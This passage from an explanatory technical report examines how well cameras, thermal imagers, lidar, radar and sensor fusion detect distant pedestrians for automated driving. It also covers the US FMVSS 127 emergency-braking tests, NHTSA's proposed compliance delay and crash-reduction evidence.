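A second model could then check those candidates. *D2SO* (Zhang, Lucero and colleagues, 2025) adapts Segment Anything, a general model that outlines objects, to street scenes with objects smaller than 24 by 24 pixels. For people, it reached a precision of 91% and a recall of 85%, against 72% and 75% for U-Net, an older network. But on a stricter measure that requires every class in an image to be right, D2SO scored 72% and U-Net 76%. D2SO also relies on boxes that mark where to look, and the paper doesn't explain where these come from during testing.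 If they came from the labels, the results show how well it outlines a person whose position is given, not how well it finds one. The paper gives no run time.

### Combining several frames

A vehicle can also gather more evidence by combining several frames. Averaging four frames doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, which offsets the drop in that ratio when a person is twice as far away. At 30 frames a second, the fourth frame arrives 0.1 seconds after the first, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

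The software has to align the frames before adding them together. In the 3,840-pixel camera with the 30-degree lens, a person crossing at 1.6 m/s at 200 metres moves 17 pixels in 0.3 seconds, about two-thirds of their own width. If the car is also turning at 1 degree a second, the whole image shifts another 37 pixels in that time. Unless the software estimates both movements and corrects for them, adding the frames would blur the person into the background.

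Combining detections across frames is easier than combining pixels. Suppose a detector has a 50% chance of finding a faint pedestrian in each frame, independently of the other frames. A tracker that requires three detections in a row accepts the person within ten frames only 51% of the time, while one that accepts any three detections in ten frames does so 95% of the time. At 30 frames per second, the tenth frame comes 0.3 seconds after the first, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 8.3 metres.

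The looser rule also lets through more false alarms. If random noise triggers the detector at a given spot in 1% of frames, the three-out-of-ten rule has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of accepting it, roughly 14 times the 1 in 126,000 chance under the three-in-a-row rule. Real misses aren't independent from frame to frame, so the gain in recall is probably smaller than in this example.

### Scoring a detector against the present

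Every method above takes time to run, which ordinary AP doesn't account for. By the time a detector finishes processing an image, the car and the people around it have moved. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) introduced a test that includes this delay. At each new video frame, it scores the system's most recent output against the current positions of objects, even if that output came from an earlier frame. A slow detector therefore loses points for outdated boxes, even if they were perfect when the camera recorded the image.

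They ran the test on Argoverse-HD at 30 frames a second, using a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

| System | Time per image | Streaming AP |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, full-size images | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector, images at one-fifth of full width | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Medium detector, half width | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| The same, choosing which frames to process | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, with tracking and forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
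| The same, at three-quarters of full width | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The accurate detector had an AP of 38.0 in the ordinary test, which ignored speed. When speed counted, its AP on small objects fell from 17.0 to 0.9. The fast detector could keep up with the video but had too few pixels to work with, so the best choice was a detector between the two.

Forecasting changed which image size was best. Li and colleagues used a Kalman filter, which estimates each object's position and speed from past detections and uses them to predict where the object is now. Once the filter compensated for part of the delay, a larger image gave better results even though it took 36 milliseconds longer to process. Choosing which frames to process also helped, because it is sometimes better to wait a few milliseconds for a new frame than to start on one that will soon be out of date.

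*Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) later trained a detector to do the forecasting itself by predicting the boxes for the next frame, which raised its streaming AP from 31.2 to 34.2. A longer version, *StreamYOLO* (2022), reports a streaming AP of 42.3 with inputs of 1,200 by 1,920 pixels, higher than with half-size images. A fast enough detector can therefore benefit from the full image despite the added delay.

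Forecasting one frame ahead works only if the delay stays close to one frame. *DaDe* (2022) reports that one detector that forecasts this way took an average of 24 milliseconds under light load and 63 under heavy load. Its worst case was 121 milliseconds, a delay of nearly four frames.

Delay affects the detection of distant pedestrians mainly when the car turns. Someone walking across the road moves 16 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, about a quarter of the width of their box at any distance, so the old box still overlaps the new one well enough to count as a correct detection. But if the car turns at 5 degrees a second, the example camera's image slides by 18 pixels in that time. The adult at 100 metres is only 14 pixels wide, so the old box misses them completely. A car can correct for this because its motion sensors measure how fast it is turning.

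### Is an extra 100 milliseconds worth it?

Suppose the detector needs a person to be 20 pixels tall. It can then detect the adult at 58 metres if the example camera's image is shrunk to 640 pixels wide, and at 117 metres if the image is 1,280 pixels wide. Even if the larger input adds 100 milliseconds of processing, a car at 100 km/h travels only 2.8 metres in that time, far less than the 58 metres of added range.

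When a pedestrian steps out close to the car, the extra processing time only does harm. In the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h with a 0.5-second delay stopped just short of a pedestrian 21 metres away. With a 0.6-second delay, it would hit them at about 14 km/h.

A vehicle can avoid the conflict by running a small, fast pass on every frame and a detailed pass on the far road every few frames. Distant people change little in the image between detailed passes. At 100 km/h, the image of someone 200 metres away grows by 1.4% in 100 milliseconds. But if both passes share one processor, the fast pass needs priority. Otherwise it may have to wait for the detailed pass to finish, which would delay detection of the people closest to the car.

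## What do thermal cameras, lidar and radar add at long range?

An ordinary camera measures the direction of a distant person precisely, but it needs light and gives only a rough estimate of distance. A thermal camera works without light because it records infrared radiation that the person emits. Lidar sends out laser pulses and radar sends out radio waves, and both measure distance directly. All three record less detail of a distant person than a good colour camera in daylight. The table shows what each records of a 1.7-metre adult.

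| Sensor | At 50 m | At 100 m | At 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera, 1,920 pixels wide, 50° | 70 pixels tall | 35 | 18 |
| Thermal camera, 640 pixels wide, 42° | 28 pixels tall | 14 | 7 |
| Thermal camera, 640 pixels wide, 30° | 40 pixels tall | 20 | 10 |
| Lidar, 0.1° between points | 112 points | 28 | 7 |
| Radar, antenna 10 cm wide | beam 1.9 m wide | 3.9 m | 7.8 m |

### Thermal cameras

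The total radiation a surface emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A face or sleeve at 30°C emits about 41% more than a road at 5°C, so a pedestrian stands out in a thermal image on a cold night, even beyond the reach of headlights. On a road at 28°C the difference is only about 3%. Asphalt in strong sun can be hotter than the person, who then appears dark against a bright background.

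Thermal cameras also have fewer pixels than colour cameras, and their lenses limit how much extra pixels can help. The smallest angle a lens can resolve is about 1.22 times the wavelength divided by the width of its opening. Thermal cameras work at wavelengths around 10 micrometres, some 20 times longer than visible light, so a 14-millimetre lens with an 11.7-millimetre opening can separate details about 10 centimetres apart at 100 metres. The two thermal cameras in the table have such lenses, and one pixel covers 12 or 9 centimetres at that distance. A denser sensor behind the same lens would add little, and a wider lens costs more.

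Those two cameras recorded the LYNRED dataset, published in July 2026 and described in *Descriptor*. Some of the researchers work for Lynred, which makes the sensors. The team mounted the thermal cameras next to colour cameras on a car roof and drove around Grenoble in all seasons, at air temperatures from 3.7 to 30°C. The dataset contains 4,000 pairs of thermal and colour images from 12 drives, with 3,168 for training and 832 for testing. Annotators labelled the thermal and colour images separately and ignored anything under 10 pixels tall. A 1.7-metre adult is 10 pixels tall at about 140 metres with the wider lens view and 198 metres with the narrower one.

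*Descriptor* calculates how tall a pedestrian should appear at 50 metres using the pinhole formula with lengths in millimetres. The focal length is 14 millimetres, the image is 480 pixels high and the adult is 1.75 metres tall. One sensor is 8.16 millimetres high, which gives:

14 × 1,750 × 480 / (50,000 × 8.16) = 28.8 pixels

The other sensor is 5.76 millimetres high and has smaller pixels, so the same adult is 40.8 pixels tall.

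The paper uses 50 metres because the US braking rule requires cars to avoid a collision at 100 km/h, but that speed applies to stopping for a vehicle ahead, and the rule sets lower speeds for pedestrians. The paper's pixel height for children in FLIR's thermal dataset is also wrong. It gives 26.8 pixels for the 1.75-metre adult and 11.9 for a one-metre child. Pixel height is proportional to real height, so the child should be 26.8 / 1.75, or about 15 pixels tall.

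The researchers compared datasets by training YOLOv8n, a small detector, on each one and testing it on the others. The table shows its AP50 for people in the LYNRED test images.

| Training images | Thermal | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| LYNRED | 60 | 51 |
| FLIR, road scenes | 49 | 36 |
| M3FD, road scenes and fixed cameras | 34 | 22 |
| LLVIP, fixed surveillance cameras | 18 | 7 |
| LYNRED, M3FD, LLVIP and part of FLIR together | 65 | 49 |

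Thermal images gave higher scores in every row. The gap may understate the benefit of thermal cameras, because the colour labels leave out people who can't be seen in the dark. Rizwan and colleagues counted 34,887 small road users in their thermal training images and 14,776 in the colour ones. The LYNRED results aren't broken down by distance or air temperature, so they don't show how much performance drops on a hot day or at 100 metres.

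A cheap thermal camera has a much shorter range. In *Pedestrian Detection and Avoidance at Night Using Multiple Sensors and Machine Learning*, Kulhandjian, Barron and colleagues fitted a car with a FLIR Lepton 3.5, which has only 160 × 120 pixels and a 57-degree view. Their detector found everyone within 15 metres, but its accuracy fell quickly after that, and it struggled beyond 25 metres, where an adult is about 10 pixels tall.

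### Lidar

Lidar measures distance to within a few centimetres and works in the dark, but it samples the scene at fixed angles. The gap between neighbouring points therefore grows with distance. If the angle between points is θ (in radians) in both directions, a flat target of width w and height h at distance Z returns about

N = w h / (Z θ)²

points. With 0.1 degrees between points, the gap at 100 metres is 17.5 centimetres. A target 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall is then about 2.9 points wide and 9.7 points high, or 28 points in all. At 200 metres it gets 7. Many lidars have wider vertical spacing. With 0.4 degrees vertically, the person returns 7 points at 100 metres and fewer than 2 at 200.

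These figures assume that every pulse produces a measurable return, but the returning light weakens with distance and dark clothes reflect little light. *CLOCs-R* (Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal, 2026) uses aiMotive, a driving dataset recorded with a 64-beam lidar. In one frame, a car at 14 metres returned about 2,000 points and another at 63 metres returned 39. If the number of points fell only with the square of distance, the second car would have returned about 100, although the two cars may have faced different ways. In scenes held out from training, 49% of cars between 100 and 200 metres had no lidar points. Pedestrians are smaller than cars, so the share of them without points is probably higher.

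With so few points, a person looks much like a pole. Fürst and colleagues found that KITTI pedestrians more than 30 metres away had an average of 18 lidar points, and the most difficult ones had 5.5. The same people covered 706 pixels in the colour image, which is usually enough to recognise a person. Their 2020 detector, LRPD, therefore uses the image to decide what an object is and lidar to decide where it is:

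1. A network outlines each person in the colour image.
2. The software projects the lidar points into the image and keeps those that fall inside an outline.
3. It places a box of average pedestrian size around each remaining point, then removes duplicates until one to five boxes remain per person.
4. A second network examines the image and the lidar points around each box, decides whether it contains a person and corrects its position.

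A single lidar point is enough to produce a box, but that point could come from the head or a foot, so the box may be too high or too low. LRPD can correct this by finding the lowest point near the box and treating it as the ground. The table shows LRPD's bird's-eye-view average precision on KITTI pedestrians of moderate difficulty.

| Detector | Sensors | All distances | Beyond 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
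| PointPillars | Lidar | 48.6 | 4.2 |
| F-PointNet | Camera to find people, lidar to place boxes | 49.6 | 12.6 |
| AVOD | Both throughout | 50.3 | 12.0 |
| LRPD, with ground correction | Both | 39.9 | 15.6 |
| LRPD, ground correction except at close range | Both | 50.0 | 15.5 |

The detector without a camera did almost as well as the others overall, but found very few people beyond 30 metres. Beyond that distance, LRPD scored about 3.5 points higher than AVOD, but its score was still low. This is partly because the scoring rule requires an IoU of 0.5 between the predicted and true footprints, so if a person's footprint is 0.8 by 0.6 metres, an error of 27 centimetres along its length counts as a miss. LRPD also can't detect someone if the image network fails to outline them or no lidar points land on them.

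Thirty metres is a short distance on a fast road, but older benchmarks contain little evidence about longer distances. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Range for 3D Object Detection* (2023), annotators labelled nuScenes out to 50 metres, KITTI to 70 and Waymo's dataset to 75. *Far3Det* (2022) argues that stopping at 50 metres hides how badly lidar detectors perform beyond that distance.

The Argoverse 2 dataset was an improvement, with labels out to at least 150 metres. In tests on it with a 200-metre range, the lidar detector *FSHNet* (2025) scored 3.2 points higher on pedestrians than the previous detector, SAFDNet. The score covers all distances together, so the gain could have come from nearby people. *Walking Further* (2026), which provides 4,500 hand-labelled lidar frames of pedestrians, still describes detection beyond 30 metres as a significant challenge.

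### Pedestrians beyond 100 metres

The clearest figures for distant pedestrians come from a lidar that also measures speed. An ordinary lidar sends short pulses and times their return. A frequency-modulated lidar sends a continuous beam whose frequency changes steadily, then compares the returning light with a copy of the outgoing light. The difference gives each point's distance and, through the Doppler effect, its speed towards or away from the sensor.

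In *AevaScenes*, Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues (2026) recorded 57,500 frames in the San Francisco Bay Area with six such lidars. Annotators labelled objects out to 400 metres, and about 40% of the sequences are from night drives. Four of the five researchers work for Aeva, which makes the lidar. The team trained four detectors with and without the speed measurement, using either one frame or five. The table gives the average precision for all pedestrians, standing or moving, for the two detectors that did best beyond 200 metres.

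| Detector and input | 0–100 m | 100–200 m | 200–400 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNeXt, one frame | 77 | 46 | 0 |
| The same, with speed | 79 | 58 | 6 |
| VoxelNeXt, five frames | 80 | 54 | 23 |
| The same, with speed | 81 | 61 | 29 |
| TransFusion, one frame | 53 | 41 | 0 |
| The same, with speed | 56 | 59 | 15 |
| TransFusion, five frames | 54 | 50 | 13 |
| The same, with speed | 54 | 50 | 33 |

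Speed data made little difference within 100 metres, where a person has enough lidar points to show a shape. Between 100 and 200 metres, it raised VoxelNeXt's single-frame score by 12 points and TransFusion's by 18. Combining five frames also helped, but collecting them takes half a second, during which a car at 60 mph travels 13 metres.

Beyond 200 metres, models detected vehicles at least as well from one frame with speed data as from five frames without it. Results for pedestrians were less consistent. Adding speed data raised TransFusion's single-frame score on moving pedestrians beyond 200 metres from 0 to 42, but VoxelNeXt scored 46 with five frames and no speed data. Within 100 metres, adding speed data to TransFusion's five-frame input lowered its score on moving pedestrians from 35 to 21.

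The test was also easier than driving in two respects. A detection counted if its centre was within a metre of the person's true centre, which is more lenient than KITTI's overlap rule, and the scoring left out anyone with fewer than five lidar points. At the 0.1-degree spacing used earlier, an adult has fewer than five points beyond about 236 metres, so the most distant people may have had little effect on the score.

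The speed measurement covers only motion along the line of sight, which is a more serious weakness here because a pedestrian crossing the road moves almost at right angles to it. The person described earlier, who is 97 metres ahead, 5.6 metres to the side and walking across at 1.6 m/s, is moving towards the sensor at about 1.6 × 5.6 / 97, or 0.09 m/s. A simple detector that Narasimhan and colleagues built without machine learning ignores everything below 0.7 m/s, so it would discard this person as background. The trained detectors can still use shape and position, but their gains on moving pedestrians probably came mainly from people walking along the road.

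### Radar

Radar has the longest range of the sensors usually fitted to cars. Beuck and colleagues put its range at 250 metres or more and note that darkness and bad weather affect radar less than they affect cameras and lidar. Radar also measures speed along the line of sight. But its range for people is much shorter than its range for cars.

Radar waves spread out on the way to the target, and the reflection spreads out again on the way back. Each trip weakens the signal with the square of distance, so the received power falls with the fourth power of distance. Doubling the distance leaves one-sixteenth of the power. A person also reflects much less than a car. If a person reflects a tenth as much power, a radar that can just detect a car at 250 metres can detect the person at 250 × (1/10)^¼, or about 140 metres.

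Radar is also poor at measuring direction. The width of its beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. Car radars mostly work at around 77 gigahertz, where the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres. An antenna 10 centimetres wide has a beam about 2.2 degrees wide, which covers 3.9 metres at 100 metres. That is wider than most traffic lanes, so the radar may not be able to tell whether a person is on the pavement or in the road. It can also merge the person with a parked car at the same distance. Imaging radars, often called 4D radars, use many antennas to get narrower beams and measure height as well. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate that these radars still produce 100 to 1,000 times fewer points per frame than lidar.

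Engineers often use speed to separate people from the background, but this method has the same problem with crossing pedestrians. After Beuck and colleagues corrected the radar speeds in the aiMotive recordings for the car's own motion, about 90% of the returns from outside labelled objects had speeds below 1 m/s, as expected for guardrails and signs. A crossing pedestrian with a line-of-sight speed of 0.09 m/s falls in the same group. The corrected speeds of labelled cars were typically off by 0.06 to 0.18 m/s, so the pedestrian's movement would be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

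Evidence on pedestrians at long range is scarce. View-of-Delft, an imaging-radar dataset with many pedestrians and cyclists, has labels only out to 50 metres. Beuck and colleagues report that a detector using only its radar scored 38.0 on average across road users, or 29.1 without the speed measurement, and did worse than the equivalent lidar detector. K-Radar has labels out to 120 metres and includes bad weather. In heavy snow, radar scored 44.5 on K-Radar and lidar scored 29.7.

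The results beyond 50 metres that Beuck and colleagues review mostly concern cars. When the aiMotive researchers added radar to lidar, average precision beyond 75 metres hardly changed overall. It rose from 46.4 to 55.0 at night but fell in heavy rain, which the researchers blamed on their simple way of combining the sensors. Beuck and colleagues' own method gained only 0.3 points from radar beyond 50 metres, but they tested it only on cars in clear daytime weather. Radar may help more at night, but a person returns a much weaker signal than a car.

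Kulhandjian and colleagues found that a small, cheap radar picked up people only within tens of metres, although its maker rates it for 60 metres. They ended up using it to check for objects between about 10 and 20 metres away.

### Gated cameras

A gated camera sends out a flash of infrared light and opens its shutter a set time later. Light takes 333 nanoseconds to travel to an object 50 metres away and back, and 667 nanoseconds to travel to one 100 metres away and back. If the shutter is open only between those times, the image shows only objects between 50 and 100 metres away. This removes the glare from fog close to the car, which would otherwise wash out a distant person. Combining several images with different delays also gives an estimate of distance.

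The gated camera depends on its own lamp, however, and the light fades with distance, as it does with headlights. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) compares its dataset with 18 earlier ones, of which only SeeingThroughFog includes a gated camera. The paper gives that dataset's effective range as 120 metres, but this figure describes the dataset as a whole, so it doesn't establish how far away a gated camera can detect a pedestrian.

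### Three ways to combine sensors

Sensor fusion can happen before, during or after detection. Each method fails differently when one sensor picks up a person and another doesn't.

Early fusion combines the measurements before a detector processes them. PointPainting, for example, labels each pixel in the camera image by type of object, then attaches that label to any lidar point that falls on the pixel. Beuck and colleagues report that this raised a lidar detector's average score on nuScenes from 40.1 to 46.4. But if a person has no lidar points, the label can't be attached to anything, and the camera's evidence is lost.

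In middle fusion, a network processes each sensor's data separately, then joins the resulting feature maps. BEVFusion does this on a grid of the road seen from above. To place the camera's features on that grid, the software must estimate each pixel's depth, and errors put a person's camera features and lidar points in different cells. If one sensor has no data for a cell, the network fills the gap with a fixed value. Palladin, Brucker and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Sparse Sensor Fusion for Long Range Perception*, use zeros. The network has to learn from examples whether a gap means that nothing is there or that the sensor can't reach that far. Only 2,448 of the labelled objects in their trucking data (0.48%) were people, so the network had few examples of them to learn from.

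Late fusion combines the detections that each sensor has produced separately. Kulhandjian and colleagues gave the thermal camera's score a weight of 75% and the colour camera's 25%, and warned the driver if the total exceeded 50%. If the colour camera's score is 100% and the thermal camera's is 0%, the total is 25% and the system gives no warning. A thermal score above 67% triggers a warning even if the colour camera's is 0%. The system computes these scores only after the radar has detected an object, so a person the radar misses never triggers a warning.

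A better rule accounts for how often each sensor misses people at that distance. Suppose a camera detector gives a shape an 80% probability of being a person, or odds of 4 to 1, and the lidar detector reports nothing. At 30 metres, where the lidar detector might find 95% of people, the missing detection multiplies the odds by 0.05 and cuts the probability to 17%. At 150 metres, where it might find only 10% of people, the odds are multiplied by 0.9 and the probability is still 78%. This example assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent and that the lidar detector rarely reports people who aren't there.

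CLOCs, a late-fusion method, learns a rule of this kind. It pairs each lidar box with overlapping camera boxes, and a small network gives the lidar box a new score based on the overlap, the two original scores and the distance. On KITTI cars, it raised average precision by 5.9 points, with the largest gains at 40 to 50 metres. It can't add a box that the lidar detector never proposed.

Beuck and colleagues found that the same method, CLOCs, lowered detection scores at longer range. For cars beyond 50 metres, the lidar detector scored 45.8 alone and 42.4 with CLOCs. Changing the network to adjust the lidar score instead of replacing it raised the result to 44.8, or 45.1 with radar, and the remaining difference from lidar alone could be due to chance. Removing all the camera boxes from the original version also raised its score, to 44.4. Five of the 21 test scenes included tunnels, where the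 camera image was badly underexposed, but none of the training scenes did. The network may therefore never have learned to discount a dark image.

### Cameras alone or several sensors?

Some developers, most prominently Tesla, argue that cameras alone are enough. Others, including Waymo, combine cameras with lidar and radar. Cameras are cheap and record far more detail of a distant person than lidar does (706 pixels versus 18 lidar points in KITTI). *Horizon3D* (Bang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) also criticises lidar for its cost and its vulnerability to bad weather, but it pairs cameras with radar.

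Ghilotti and colleagues' results show both the strength and the weakness of cameras at long range. They recorded highway driving from a truck and trained several detectors on the same data. The table gives average precision over nine kinds of object, including people. The first row is for boxes drawn in the image and the other three are for boxes placed in three-dimensional space, so only those three are directly comparable.

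| Detector | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, camera, boxes in the image | 63.9 | 54.6 | 43.2 |
| Far3D, camera, boxes in space | 35.5 | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| TransFusion, lidar, boxes in space | 30.1 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| BEVFusion, lidar and camera, boxes in space | 32.3 | 22.8 | 22.7 |

Within 50 metres, the camera did better than lidar. Beyond 150 metres, a camera detector could still find many objects in the image, but Far3D placed almost none of them correctly in space. The main difficulty is estimating distance. Between 150 and 250 metres, the average distance error was 28 metres for the best method using a single camera view and 20 metres for the best one using a pair of cameras.

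Part of this is due to the computing budget. Ghilotti and colleagues note that the camera-based networks had to shrink the 8-megapixel images by a factor of three, which removes much of the detail that matters at long range. Camera-only detectors are also improving. *SimPB++* (2026) did better than Far3D on Argoverse 2 in every distance band out to 150 metres.

A score near zero also overstates the problem for braking. On a wet road, a car at 100 km/h needs 138 metres to stop, given the 1.5-second delay used earlier. If the camera places a pedestrian at 200 metres and might be 28 metres out, the planner can assume 172 metres and still has room to slow down. The camera also measures direction well. One pixel of the example camera covers only about 10 centimetres at 200 metres, so it can measure the sideways movement that lidar and radar speed measurements miss. But if the distance error is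 larger than average, the car may brake much too late, and on a curve a wrong distance can put the person in the wrong lane.

Palladin and colleagues tested the same choice on another trucking dataset, with a range of 250 metres. The camera-only detector BEVFormer scored 23.7 and the lidar-only PointPillars scored 39.3. Adding cameras through BEVFusion raised the score only to 40.1. Their own fusion method, which uses lidar to improve the distance estimate for each camera pixel, scored 52.6. It still scored 49.6 without pretraining on unlabelled recordings, so most of the gain came from the network's design. They don't report a separate score for people.

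Adding cameras to lidar seems to help most with detecting smaller road users. *Fully Sparse Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023) compared a lidar detector with a version that also used cameras on the Argoverse 2 dataset. The cameras raised average precision for cyclists from 57.4 to 65.1 within 50 metres, and from 17.0 to 31.1 between 50 and 100 metres. Cyclists are closer in size to pedestrians than cars are, so these results are better evidence about pedestrians than the car results, though they stop at 100 metres.

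Pairing cameras with radar costs less than adding lidar, but results at long range have so far been poor. Bang and colleagues' detector, which tracks each object's movement to combine several frames, beat the previous best radar-camera method on a trucking dataset by 1.6 points of average precision. CRN, another radar-camera method, outperformed a lidar detector on nuScenes cars at 30 to 100 metres, but the nuScenes lidar has only 32 beams, which made it a weak baseline. Beuck and colleagues also point out that CRN scored only 7.0 at 60 to 100 metres.

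The case for adding other sensors to cameras is strongest at night, because a colour camera can't record a person in dark clothes beyond the headlights, however good its detection network is. In the Tempe crash, radar detected the woman well before she became visible in the forward camera's video. Thermal cameras, lidar and radar can all detect a person in such darkness, but at long range each records too little detail to reliably identify them as a person without another sensor.

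## Do production cars and robotaxis stop in time?

Detector scores come from recorded images, but a production car must also track the pedestrian, decide to brake and then stop. Engineers can test the whole sequence by driving the car at a moving dummy. Crash records give a rougher measure of how well cars do this on real roads.

### What the US rule requires

In 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds when loaded. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, under *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

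The system must work over a wider range of speeds than the rule allows NHTSA to test. For a vehicle ahead, it must work from 10 to 145 km/h (90 mph). In tests where nobody brakes, the car must not touch a stopped vehicle when it approaches at up to 80 km/h. In other tests, at 70 to 100 km/h (62 mph), the driver also brakes moderately one second after the car's warning, so the 62 mph often quoted for this rule assumes some help from the driver.

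The system must warn the driver about pedestrians and brake for them automatically at speeds from 10 to 73 km/h (45 mph). The tests only go up to 65 km/h.

| Scenario | Dummy | Car's speed | Dummy's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right, would hit near the car's right side | Adult | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Day |
| Crossing from the right, would hit the middle of the car | Adult | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Day and dark |
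| Crossing from the left | Adult | 10–60 km/h | 8 km/h | Day |
| Crossing from the right, behind two parked cars | Child | 10–50 km/h | 5 km/h | Day |
| Standing in the car's path, facing away | Adult | 10–55 km/h | 0 | Day and dark |
| Walking along the road, away from the car | Adult | 10–65 km/h | 5 km/h | Day and dark |

"Dark" means at most 0.2 lux, about the light of a full moon, and NHTSA runs the dark tests once with low beams and once with high beams. The car has to avoid the dummy completely, so slowing from 60 to 10 km/h before hitting it counts as a failure.

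In other ways the tests are easier than a real street. The track is dry and has very good grip, and there is no rain or fog. Apart from the parked cars in the child test, nothing may stand within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path, so the detector has no signposts or trees to confuse with a person. Two other tests check for needless braking, one with a steel plate on the road and one with a gap between two parked cars. Neither includes a person who stays standing at the kerb, which is the case that makes prediction hard.

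### What the tests demand of a detector

The hardest crossing test for a detector is in the dark at 60 km/h. The run starts four seconds before the car would hit the dummy, when the car is 66.7 metres away. The dummy stands 4 metres to the right of the car's centre line and needs at least 2.9 seconds to reach it. The table uses the earlier stopping formula, with braking at 7 m/s², and the same example camera.

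| Moment | Distance | Adult's pixel height (full / shrunk) |
|---|---|---|
| Run begins | 67 m | 52 / 17 |
| Latest moment the dummy can start walking | 48 m | 73 / 24 |
| Last moment to detect it, with a 1.5-second delay | 45 m | 78 / 26 |
| Last moment to detect it, with a 0.5-second delay | 28 m | 124 / 41 |

A car can pass the test without detecting anyone less than about 78 pixels tall in the full-resolution image. Even at 73 km/h, the highest speed at which the system must work, a car with a 1.5-second delay has to detect an adult when they are about 58 pixels tall. In the shrunken image, that adult is only about 20 pixels tall.

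Deciding to brake is the harder part. With the 0.5-second delay, the system has to decide while the dummy is still about 2.3 metres from the car's centre line, or roughly 1.4 metres outside the path of a car 1.8 metres wide. The system can detect and track the dummy while it stands still, but has about a second of the dummy's walking from which to predict where it is going.

In the child test, the dummy starts behind two parked cars that may stand as little as 2.2 metres from the approaching car's centre line. By similar triangles, the child comes into view about 1.65 seconds before impact, when a car at 50 km/h is 23 metres away. Braking takes 14 of those metres, which leaves about 0.66 seconds before the car must start braking. The child is then roughly 100 pixels tall at full resolution and 33 on the shrunken image, so reacting quickly matters far more than detecting from far away. On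 a wet road, with braking at 4 m/s², braking alone would take 24 metres, so the car could not stop in time however fast it reacted.

The rule therefore covers city speeds, at which pedestrians in the car's path look fairly large. It sets no pedestrian requirement above 73 km/h, where detecting pedestrians who look small starts to matter. The Uber car in Tempe was travelling at about 70 km/h when its radar first detected the woman, which is faster than in any of the crossing tests.

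### The proposed delay

In the 2024 notice that created the rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA argued that the technology was mature enough to require. Many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided the test dummy, some at higher speeds than the agency's test procedures then used. The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year in vehicle-to-vehicle and pedestrian crashes combined.

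Carmakers objected to the rule. In November 2024, NHTSA corrected an error in the child test and clarified the warning signals but rejected other requests, according to a Federal Register notice of the same title (2024). In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents most large carmakers, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. In *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in April 2026 that the lawsuit and a regulatory freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form.

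On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving large carmakers' deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. NHTSA based the delay on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment, and NHTSA has asked for data on needless braking and on whether carmakers can meet the tests.

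The announcement gives no failure rates, speeds or model names, so it is hard to judge how far the cars fell short. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a car can avoid the dummy in most runs, as many did in the tests behind the 2024 rule, and still fail a standard that forbids any contact at any speed in the range, in daylight or darkness. But the agency knew in 2024 how strict its standard was, which is why it gave carmakers five years to meet it.

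Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group is an alliance of safety organisations and insurers. It points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking, and that the government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

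The 90% figure is weak evidence that carmakers could comply by 2029. Most of those systems were installed under a voluntary commitment that 20 carmakers made in 2016. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do much better than that, but the tests use another vehicle as the target, and the commitment never required systems to detect pedestrians.

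The comparison with driverless cars is a stronger argument, because it suggests that the necessary sensing technology exists. But those cars carry far more expensive sensors and computers than an ordinary family car, so the dispute is partly about cost.

NHTSA's tests of 2025 models are part of the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which rates cars for buyers but can't keep a car off the market. In December 2024 the agency decided to add pedestrian braking to the programme from model year 2026, then postponed it by a year (NHTSA, 2025). Carmakers had asked for more time because the agency had not yet published the procedures for a different set of tests, which measure how well a car's front protects a pedestrian it hits (Insurance Journal, 2025). NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, from September 2026, gives injury-protection results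 for 102 models from 10 carmakers, but doesn't report whether the cars would have stopped.

### Does pedestrian braking prevent crashes?

On the road, cars with pedestrian braking have fewer pedestrian crashes. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* compared otherwise similar cars with and without the system, using models on which it was an optional extra. One method counted pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle per year. The other compared each group's pedestrian crashes with its crashes of a kind that the system can't affect. If cars with the system were driven less, or by more careful people, both kinds of crash should fall together, so only an extra drop in pedestrian crashes is evidence that the system works.

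The reduction was 25% to 27%, depending on the method. But the researchers found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lights, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. The result for fast roads is the most relevant to small pedestrians, because cars there have to detect people from far away. It could partly reflect the small number of pedestrian crashes on such roads, which makes a modest benefit hard to detect.

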